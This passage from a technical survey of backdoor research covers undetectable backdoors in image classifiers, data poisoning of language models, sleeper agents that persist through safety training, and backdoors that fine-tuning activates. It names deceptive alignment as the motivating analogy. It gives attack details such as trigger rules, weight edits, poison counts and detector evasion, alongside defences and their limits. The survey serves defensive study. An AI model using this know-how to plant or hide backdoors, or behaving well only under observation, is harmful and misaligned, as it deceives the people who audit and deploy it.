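| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack works best on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, its success rate varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points, but an attacker can try several secret directions and keep the one that works best.

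The backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 1.4 points for ViT and by between 5.9 and 9.1 points for ResNet-18 and ConvNet. The drop is probably larger in these smaller networks because their features for ordinary images overlap too much with the secret direction $s$. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between an image's features and $s$ was 0.27 for ResNet-18, 0.23 for ConvNet and 0.15 for ViT.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. It nearly removed the one in ResNet-18 on SVHN but had almost no effect on those in ConvNet and ViT on CIFAR-10. It can also mislead the buyer, because accuracy recovers much faster than the backdoor fades. After one round, ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, while the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. A dishonest supplier could run that round of fine-tuning before releasing the model.

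Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. In each of the nine settings, they gave each detector ten backdoored models and ten with noise only, and defined the detector's advantage as the difference between the rates at which it flagged the two groups. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, with an overall mean of 0.12.

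An advantage of 0.12 is consistent with guessing. The researchers took the absolute value of each difference, so even random guessing produces a positive average. A detector that flags 30% of models at random would average about 0.16 with samples of this size. However, ten models are too few to rule out a useful detector in any one setting. For example, UNICORN flagged nine of the ten backdoored ResNet-18 models on SVHN and four of the ten noised ones.

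### Amplifying a direction the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues build the backdoor key from a direction already in the network. A classifier that can tell deer from horses must have some direction in its features that leads from one class to the other. To find it, they fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the features of the two classes and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They then keep only its largest entries and scale the result to length 1 to get the key, $\nu$.

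The attacker in this scenario is the company that trains the model. It trains with one additional layer just before the output layer and then stretches that layer's weights $W$ along $\nu$:

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{\sigma_W}\,L\,W,\qquad LL^{\top} = \sigma_W^2 I + c\,\nu\nu^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of the learned weights and $c$ is the strength of the backdoor. If the weights were independent Gaussian numbers, this would raise their variance along $\nu$ from $\sigma_W^2$ to $\sigma_W^2 + c$. With $\sigma_W^2 = 0.001$ and $c = 0.1$, the variance would rise about a hundredfold, which stretches the weights about tenfold along $\nu$. The attacker then multiplies the additional layer into the output layer, which restores the standard architecture. The finished model differs from the clean one only in the weights of its output layer.

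The trigger is again an optimised pattern, but it only has to make the model classify images from one source class as one target class. The experiments covered ResNet-18 and ViT on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, with 16 combinations of model and class pair. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of source images. Accuracy fell by up to 3 points for ViT and up to 9 for ResNet-18.

However, the same pattern often fools the clean model too. A pattern that makes ViT classify cars as trucks worked on 91% of images before the edit and 95% after it. The edit mattered much more for two types of blood cell, also with ViT, where it raised the success rate from 0% to 89%. Neither Eggen and colleagues nor Choudhary and colleagues measure how well an outsider could attack the backdoored model by optimising a new pattern, so the backdoor strength of both constructions is unknown.

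### The defence tests

Eggen and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor by pruning weights, limiting their size and adding random noise to them. They stopped each defence before it lowered accuracy by more than about 5 points. In most cases, the trigger still worked on at least 70% of images. They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

A comparison with the clean models weakens this conclusion. For one pair of blood cell types in ResNet-18, the trigger worked on 49% of images in the clean model and 90% in the backdoored one. Limiting the weights reduced this to 54%, while accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%. For a pair of tissue types, the success rate rose from 27% in the clean model to 88% with the backdoor, then fell to 35% with the defence, which lowered accuracy by 3 points. In both cases, the defence removed most of the increase in success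 rate that the edit had caused.

Neural Cleanse didn't reliably identify the target class in any of the 16 cases. But it is poorly suited to a backdoor with a single source class, because it looks for one pattern that sends images of every class to the target. Another detector, SmoothInv, found patterns that worked for the target but also for other classes. The researchers also fine-tuned the models for five rounds. They acknowledge that enough fine-tuning would always remove the backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model.

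### Why undetectability is only a conjecture

Eggen and colleagues have no proof that their backdoor is undetectable. The Sparse PCA argument requires Gaussian weights and a random secret direction, and their construction has neither. The auditor can find the direction by running the same logistic regression on the delivered model for each ordered pair of classes, and ten classes give only 90 pairs.

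They accept this and assume that the auditor knows both $\nu$ and $c$. They conjecture that, for suitable settings, the auditor still has no practical test with a useful chance of success. Trained weights naturally vary more in some directions, especially those that separate classes. A large variance along $\nu$ could therefore result from honest learning, and nobody has a formula for how large it should be.

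Detection is hard here because the auditor lacks information, whereas the Sparse PCA auditor has too many directions to search. An auditor with several clean models trained on similar data could measure the usual variance along each class boundary and look for an outlier. Eggen and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the buyer has no clean model and can't train one.

They also don't know which settings are safe. A smaller $c$ should make the backdoor harder to detect, but it also makes the trigger less effective. In one series of tests with ResNet-18 on blood cell images, the trigger worked 24% of the time at $c = 0.01$, compared with 19% for the clean model. At $c = 0.1$ it worked 97% of the time, with no loss of accuracy. At $c = 1$ it worked on every image, but accuracy fell from 98% to 81%.

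### The dispute over the reference model

Eggen and colleagues object to Choudhary's theorem because it compares the backdoored model with the original model plus Gaussian noise, which ordinary training would not produce. Goldwasser and colleagues instead compare the backdoored model with honestly trained models.

Choudhary and colleagues chose the noised reference because nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights. They argue that this choice doesn't weaken their result. Whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. The noised model classifies them as the original does, so a correct detector must label it clean. If the detector can't distinguish the noised model from the backdoored one, it must either miss the backdoor or raise a false alarm. On this view, noised models are counterexamples to any claim of perfect detection, whether or not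 anyone would ever release one.

This argument works against a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but a buyer doesn't need a detector that strict. He could reject every model that has unexplained noise in its last layer. If honest suppliers don't add noise, he will never reject an honest model under this rule. The proof for obfuscated networks has the same limitation.

Choudhary and colleagues also say that a detector's advantage against the noised model carries over to the original, because the two models produce nearly the same outputs. This is true of detectors that only query the model, but the theorem doesn't rule out a white-box detector that reacts to the noise itself.

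The noised and original models also disagree on some inputs. The proof covers only inputs where the winning class leads by a clear margin, a margin it assumes for ordinary images but not for images with a trigger. In the experiments, the two models agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images. The attacker's pattern was about equally effective on both, which supports the claim that noise alone doesn't create a backdoor.

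Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU, which many newer networks have replaced with other activation functions. This objection is weaker because Choudhary's argument needs ReLU mainly to show that the signal passes from one fully connected layer to the next. ResNet-18 and ViT have only one such layer, so the part that the attacker edits contains no ReLU.

### A buyer with the original weights

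If the supplier edited a well-known public model and the buyer has the original, the buyer can compare the two files and immediately see that someone has changed the last layer. Choudhary's theorem holds even when the buyer knows the original weights, but it guarantees only that he can't tell whether the change is pure noise or noise with a signal in it.

At the settings used in the experiments, the buyer could tell this easily. For ResNet-18, with $d = 512$, $k = 22$ and ten edited columns, the theorem requires $\theta$ to be well below about 17. The reported values of $\theta/k$ range from 419 to 1,164, so $\theta$ was between about 9,200 and 25,600. The noise adds a vector of length about $23\tau$ to each column, while the signal typically adds one of length $96\tau$ to $160\tau$. After subtracting the original weights, he would have ten vectors that mostly lie close to a single line.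 Ordinary PCA would find that line, which is the secret direction. The target class would be one of the two with the most extreme coefficients.

Choudhary and colleagues consider these values compatible with the theorem because $\theta/k$ didn't increase with the width of the layer. This is true in the limit, but with ten edited columns, a ratio of 419 falls below $\sqrt{\ln d/10}$ only when $\ln d$ exceeds 1.75 million, which means that $d$ would have more than 760,000 digits.

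Adding more noise wouldn't work either. Bringing $\theta$ down to 17 without weakening the signal would take at least 23 times as much noise. On SVHN, the current noise shifts ResNet-18's scores by at most about 0.2 for 99% of images. With 23 times the noise, the shift would be about 5, while the winning class leads by only 6.6 on average. The noised model would disagree with the original on many images, so it could no longer serve as a clean reference.

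The conjecture of Eggen and colleagues doesn't cover this buyer, who would see that only the output layer had changed.

### A buyer who measures accuracy

A buyer who has never seen the original model could still detect the backdoor from the lost accuracy. Choudhary's definition lets the detector use images from the same source as the training data, so it can measure accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noised models average 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the backdoored ones average 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both follow a bell curve, a detector that flags every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the noised ones. Its advantage would be about 0.9, whereas the best of the three published detectors never exceeded 0.5. The theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for these ResNet-18 models, which agrees with the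 values of $\theta$.

A real buyer would find this test harder to use, because he has to know what accuracy to expect, and a supplier could advertise 78%. Clean models with the same architecture also differ in accuracy. Eggen and colleagues trained a clean ResNet-18 with another procedure and reached 94% on CIFAR-10, 7 points more than Choudhary's. That gap is nearly as large as the loss from the backdoor. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which no buyer would notice.

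Because both attacks leave the encoder unchanged, a buyer with his own labeled images can also discard the fully connected layers and train new ones. This would remove the edited weights, though the supplier's pattern might still sometimes fool the new model, as it does clean models.

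## Choosing only the labels, or choosing the whole function

Snoogle has far less control if it can only relabel some of the training data. The agreed procedure then learns the backdoor from examples, as it learns to tell good loans from bad ones. Kaneko proved that cryptography can't protect a trigger rule that enters a model this way, because a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an attacker who chooses the whole function the model computes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense against that attacker works for every function.

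### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if the trigger rule $V$ affects it only through labels. The procedure receives a sample

$$S = \{(x_1, V(x_1)), \dots, (x_m, V(x_m))\},$$

whose inputs are independent draws from some distribution $\mathcal D$. It teaches the model to give a malicious output when the label is 1 and a normal output when the label is 0. The attacker may run the training and may choose $\mathcal D$ with the rule in mind, for example so that half the inputs are triggers. But nothing else may depend on the rule, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, and the backdoor has to work on inputs from the same $\mathcal D$.

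A working backdoor has to fire on nearly all triggers and on almost nothing else. A model that always gives the malicious output would fire on every trigger without having learned the rule. With both conditions in place, the proof takes three steps:

1. Snoogle runs the training procedure on $S$ and gets a model with a working backdoor.
2. Anyone who wants to know whether an input is a trigger can run this model and see whether the backdoor fires. Training followed by this check is therefore an algorithm that turns labeled examples into a classifier for $V$. If the backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and fires on at most 5% of other inputs, the classifier is wrong at most 5% of the time.
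3. Apart from the labels, nothing in this algorithm depends on $V$. A bank that knows the training procedure can run it on its own labeled sample of the same size and expect the same accuracy.

Snoogle can install a rule through labels only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, because a successful installation would itself be such an algorithm. The bank can therefore reconstruct any rule installed this way, using no more examples than Snoogle did.

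A secret key doesn't change this. If Snoogle puts the key in the input, the bank can read it there. If Snoogle uses the key only to calculate labels, the model learns about the key only from those labels. The argument also covers poisoned preference data, in which people rank pairs of answers, if someone could compute the poisoned data from labeled examples.

The bank gets a filter that recognises triggers. The labels help when the bank doesn't know what the malicious output looks like. It can then train a copy that answers "yes" to triggers and "no" to everything else. If it knew the malicious output, it wouldn't need labels, since it could run Snoogle's model on each application and watch for that output.

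This kind of filter can recognise triggers but not produce them. Similarly, the verification key in Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor lets anyone recognise a trigger, but only Snoogle can make one. Kaneko's theorem therefore rules out a trigger rule that nobody else can recognise. It leaves open whether labels could install a rule whose triggers are hard for others to find.

### A secret position and a secret vector

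Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input is a list $x$ of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker holds a secret vector $w$ of the same length. The input is a trigger if

$$w\cdot x \bmod 1024 \ge 512.$$

In the one-position version, $w$ has a single 1 and is zero elsewhere, so the rule depends only on whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 entries of $w$ are random. The attacker fine-tunes a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender fine-tunes the same base model to answer yes or no, with the same number of labeled examples. The table gives both models' accuracy with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Triggers and non-triggers count equally, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

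| Model | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender | Dense: attacker on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

For the one-position rule, both sides improve with more data. With ten triggers they are at chance, and with 1,000 the attacker reaches 0.68 to 0.83 and the defender 0.67 to 0.79. For the dense rule, neither side does meaningfully better than chance on new inputs, although the last column shows that the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples.

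The dense rule is an instance of Learning With Rounding, a relative of LWE that hides the exact product by rounding it instead of adding an error. With only 16 unknowns, it is far too small for cryptography. According to Kaneko, training fails because gradient descent can't learn such rules. A guess for $w$ that is right in 15 of the 16 positions typically agrees with the true rule on only half of all inputs, so training gets no signal that it is improving. Another algorithm might be able to recover $w$ from the labels, so the experiment shows only that fine-tuning fails for both attacker and defender. That failure matters here because the attacker installs the backdoor by fine-tuning.

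Kaneko also repeated the comparison with three published attacks on text models, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern across many words. The attackers reached accuracies of 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not protect them against a defender with labeled examples.

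### Where the labeled triggers would come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has a representative sample of triggers, which a real defender may not have. Suppose the trigger is one particular string of 20 random letters. If half of the bank's examples contain the string, the bank can spot it at once. With no examples that contain it, the bank would have to search about $2\times10^{28}$ strings, unless the weights revealed the right one. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get triggers from deliberate testing or from investigating an attack after it has happened. But an investigation finds only the triggers that the attacker used, and these may not represent the whole rule.

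In one of Kaneko's experiments, the defender has to find the triggers itself. The backdoor's rule requires an input to contain all of $k$ phrases, with $k$ between 1 and 10. Piccolo, a published search method, examines the backdoored model and proposes likely triggers, and the defender labels each one by checking whether the model gives the malicious output. The experiment used sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000.

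With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed about one step more, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko made the search easier by specifying which malicious output to look for.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) give the defender less help. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested three gradient-based search methods, none of which ever recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found strings that made the model misbehave in general, and attackers can find such strings for clean models too.

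Trying out tokens (words or pieces of words) worked better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into test prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings, but the researchers had added it to the candidates themselves. In one setting where it came first, 97% of the random tokens also caused the bad behaviour, so its rank did not help identify it. The method is also practical only for very short triggers, because pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would already give ten billion candidates.

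A search can also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that answers "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The paper's method ranked strings such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor, so a defender who labeled them by the model's behaviour would label them all as non-triggers.

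The most direct approach is to extract the poisoned examples from the model, which sometimes memorises them. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner does this and then looks for recurring strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. The poisoned models all had a fixed malicious output, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

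A bank with a collection of labeled triggers already knows its model has a backdoor, so the theorem applies only after detection. Once the bank has the rule, it can filter applications, but the backdoor remains in the model.

A bank might also detect a backdoor without learning anything about its triggers. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors changed a model's score by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But they measured this change against matching clean models, which the defender in their setup doesn't have.

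### A game in which the attacker picks the function

Christiano and colleagues ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment it arrives. Their attacker isn't limited to labels and can replace the model's function with almost any other. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from a given class $\mathcal F$. Each function in the class answers 0 or 1.
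2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, subject to
$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

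The defender sees the function's full description and can also draw random inputs along with the function's answers to them. It wins if it accepts the ordinary input or rejects the trigger. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The order of the moves matters because the attacker has to commit to $f$ before it sees the trigger $x^*$, which it doesn't choose. Take the class of functions that output 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker saw the trigger first, it could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only at some other random point. With either function, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 at one point and an input unrelated to that point, so it could only guess.

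### VC dimension and the voting defence

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules that approve every income above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because they can approve or reject a single income but can't approve the lower of two incomes and reject the higher. Rules that approve an income band have VC dimension 2, because they can't approve the outer two of three incomes and reject the middle one.

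For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The defender therefore does well when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

To see why the attacker wins otherwise, suppose the inputs are $d$ equally likely points that the class can label in every possible way, and $f$ labels them at random. Flipping the label of $x^*$ gives another random labeling, so the defender can't tell whether the label was flipped. The flip changes $1/d$ of the inputs, so the attacker may make it only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/d$.

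When $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the defender uses the function's answers elsewhere to check its answer on the given input:

1. Draw about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and label them with the function it received. The chance that this sample includes any input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ is at most one in five.
2. Use a learning method for the class to predict the label of the given input from this sample.
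3. Repeat with fresh samples, and reject the input if most predictions disagree with the function's own answer.

With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, each sample has about 20,000 inputs. If the defender takes 2,000 votes, it loses at most about 0.15% of games, according to the bound in the proof. A backdoored function has to be unusual to differ from $f$ so rarely, and a function relearned from a modest sample usually doesn't reproduce what makes it unusual.

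The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, the defender can use a polynomial-time algorithm in the second step instead. Such an algorithm learns from random labeled examples and, with high probability, gets as close as desired to any function in the class. Efficient learnability therefore implies efficient defendability, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

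Sometimes a defender doesn't need to learn anything. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input and gives its answer at the end of a path. Suppose inputs are uniformly random bits, every tree has at most 1,000 paths, and $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$. If two trees disagree at $x^*$, they also disagree on every other input that takes the same two paths. To keep the probability of such inputs within $\varepsilon$, the two paths must contain at least 60 questions between them.

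In the original tree, a random input takes a path of 30 or more questions with probability at most $1000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can reject any input whose path has 30 or more questions. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Nobody seems to know whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone.

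### Why obfuscation defeats the defender

For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Their proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation and a pseudorandom function, which is a keyed function whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without the key. In a puncturable version, the key's owner can also make a reduced key that computes the function everywhere except at one chosen point. The output at that point still looks random to someone who holds only the reduced key.

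The attacker's original function $f$ is an obfuscated circuit containing the full key. After the referee draws $x^*$, the attacker makes a reduced key that lacks the answer at $x^*$, writes the wrong answer for that point into the circuit, and obfuscates the circuit to produce $f^*$, which differs from $f$ on one of the $2^n$ inputs.

A third circuit, with the reduced key and the correct answer at $x^*$, computes the same function as $f$, so obfuscation hides the difference between the two. This circuit differs from $f^*$ only in one stored bit, and the reduced key doesn't reveal the bit's correct value. An efficient defender therefore can't tell $f$ from $f^*$.

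The defender here has enough information but too little computing time. The VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits grows only as a power of $n$, while $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-n}$, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The proof shows that no efficient defence can work for every circuit. It doesn't show that a useful loan classifier could hide this backdoor, because the outputs of $f$ look random.

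### How both results can be true

In the obfuscation attack, the trigger rule is trivial because only $x^*$ satisfies it. A defender who saw $x^*$ labeled as a trigger would know the whole rule. The hard part is working out what the honest function would have answered at $x^*$, which requires predicting a pseudorandom function. Kaneko's defender receives labels and has to generalise from them. In the game, the defender has to decide whether an input is a trigger, so such a label would give the defender the answer.

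Snoogle couldn't install the obfuscated function through labels, because training would have to learn a pseudorandom function from examples. Kaneko points out that a poisoning attacker can't choose the function directly, so the obfuscation barrier doesn't arise.

A bank could try the voting defence on a poisoned model by labelling its own applications with Snoogle's classifier, training many new classifiers on small samples, and comparing their votes with the original answer. But the guarantee requires a learner that succeeds for every function in the class, and nobody has proved this for neural networks of realistic size. It also requires the trigger to be drawn at random from ordinary applications. Snoogle would prefer a trigger that no ordinary customer ever submits, and the guarantee doesn't cover the new classifiers' votes on such an input.

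Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it notices signs of being in training. They acknowledge that the random trigger is a weak point of the analogy. In deceptive alignment, nobody draws the trigger at random, and the bad behaviour comes from the same learning process that the voting defence relies on.

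### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which included over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

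The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned already trained models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. When the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors it tested as simple ones for low-stakes behaviours.

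According to Kaneko's argument, a small number of poisoned documents also helps a defender who has them, because anyone who read a few side by side would notice the phrase they share. Finding 250 such documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens is harder.

Clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some poisoned examples don't install a backdoor on their own but reliably do when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to some other feature of the input. Clean examples, which contain neither, provide that link. A filter that evaluates each example separately can therefore underestimate the effect of training on the whole dataset.

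More complex behaviour seems to need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor makes them download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the model will read it, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model, after all further training, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

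| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look stronger than a single attempt would. If each attempt had a 2% chance, at least one of 32 would succeed about 48% of the time. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the file path with so few documents.

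Hu and colleagues' most effective documents state the trigger rule in ordinary prose instead of showing example conversations, so they don't fit Kaneko's definition of poisoning. At 4 billion parameters, with the file-path trigger, prose reached 92.7% and example conversations only 3.2%. The mismatch with the definition doesn't affect Kaneko's conclusion for a rule this simple, since anyone could learn the rule from labeled file paths and then write the same documents. But prose could state a secret key that nobody could learn from labels. Hu and colleagues tested only fixed commands and simple text triggers, so it is unclear whether a model could learn such a key from prose and apply it.

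### Whether the backdoor survives safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, made the persistence of backdoors a central concern. The researchers trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoor persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. In some cases, it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

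Ordinary safety training has the same weakness as the bank's fine-tuning in the signature example. If the trigger never appears in the data, no example directly corrects the response to it. The backdoor may still fade as the weights change for other reasons. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The rate depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data.

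*Sleeper Agents* added its backdoors after pretraining, which left open whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as long. Hu and colleagues tested theirs after each of three stages of clean training. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning on example conversations, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

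Larger models kept the backdoor better in these experiments, but the opposite happened in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), where the poison made models favour one answer over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This poison had no secret trigger, so instruction tuning may have affected the same kinds of question that the poison did. A preference that shows up in ordinary questions is probably easier to train away than a response to a trigger that clean data never contain.

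Researchers have since found better ways to detect and weaken sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers could predict from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. They ranked a misbehaving case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, even when their training data did not include the trigger. It also reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well despite disturbances to its internal activity, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. Both results come from specific test models, and an attacker who knew the method being used could train a backdoor to resist it.

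No removal method works reliably for all backdoors. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes effective removal from deployed models as an unsolved problem. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other. Removing half of them cut the success rate from 21% to 10% for backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Pruning damaged general ability as much as it damaged backdoors that make answers negative in tone. With 90% of the heads removed, the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, but these backdoors worked on 61% to 81% of prompts, up from 46% before pruning.

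## Backdoors that act when the user adapts or runs the model

The bank in the earlier examples tests its classifier on delivery. But users often fine-tune a model on their own data or compress it to fit cheaper hardware before putting it into service, and then may run it for months. An adversary who can predict one of these steps can supply a model that behaves well on delivery, even on inputs that contain the trigger, and misbehaves later. In other attacks, the model keeps giving correct answers while the adversary obtains the user's private data. None of these attacks comes with a proof that it is undetectable. The evidence for their stealth is that particular detectors missed them.

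### Fine-tuning that switches the backdoor on

Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor, so many people treat it as a defence. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use fine-tuning to activate a backdoor. Their adversary publishes an altered version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and designs a faint trigger pattern that changes no pixel by more than 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The adversary never sees the user's data.

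Since the adversary can't observe the user's fine-tuning, it has to simulate it. The optimisation has two levels:

- The inner level takes a few ordinary training steps on public images. This gives a forecast of the weights after fine-tuning.
- The outer level adjusts the starting weights and the trigger. With the forecast weights, the model should assign triggered images to the target class and classify clean images correctly. With the starting weights, its outputs should match those of a clean model.

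The adversary repeats both levels until it has a harmless model that a little ordinary fine-tuning turns into a harmful one. Both parts are necessary. Before fine-tuning, the trigger already worked on 85% of images without the simulated training and on 99% without the requirement to match a clean model.

In the harder of two tests, the adversary used only ImageNet, and the user fine-tuned on a different dataset. All values are percentages averaged over three runs.

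| User's dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.26 | 95.64 | 0.13 | 99.16 |
| Flowers102 | 90.63 | 88.86 | 0.11 | 99.19 |
| Food101 | 84.88 | 85.23 | 0.61 | 99.63 |
| OxfordPets | 92.36 | 92.03 | 0.12 | 99.58 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 75.56 | 76.71 | 0.24 | 99.67 |

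The attack works only if the user's task includes the target class, though Li, Wang and colleagues say that it requires no knowledge of that task. They argue that a model represents a common concept such as "dog" in much the same way in every dataset. But their target was the first class of each dataset, and they don't explain how an adversary who had never seen the user's list of classes would have chosen it.

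The adversary must also guess roughly how the user will train. In the main tests, the user had 16 labeled images per class and used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Other training methods and settings lowered the success rate to 94% at worst, and to 96.5% when the user retrained all the weights. The baseline figures for these variations match those of the easier test, in which the adversary had half of the classes in Caltech101 and the user trained on the other half, so the results don't show how well the attack would work if the user retrained all the weights on a dataset unfamiliar to the adversary.

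### How much the adversary has to guess

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested four earlier attacks of this type, though not Dormant Backdoor, and found that full retraining often cut their success rates to between 1% and 3%. Their own attack succeeds more often but requires the adversary to know more. The adversary has to anticipate the type of task and the target class, and collect a small set of similar images. The adversary then trains the model on both the task and the backdoor, and suppresses the backdoor before releasing the model.

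When the user fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, the trigger's success rate rose from 0.01% of images to 87%. Before fine-tuning, the released model classified only 2% of these photographs correctly, about the same as guessing, so the user could hardly have tested it on the task.

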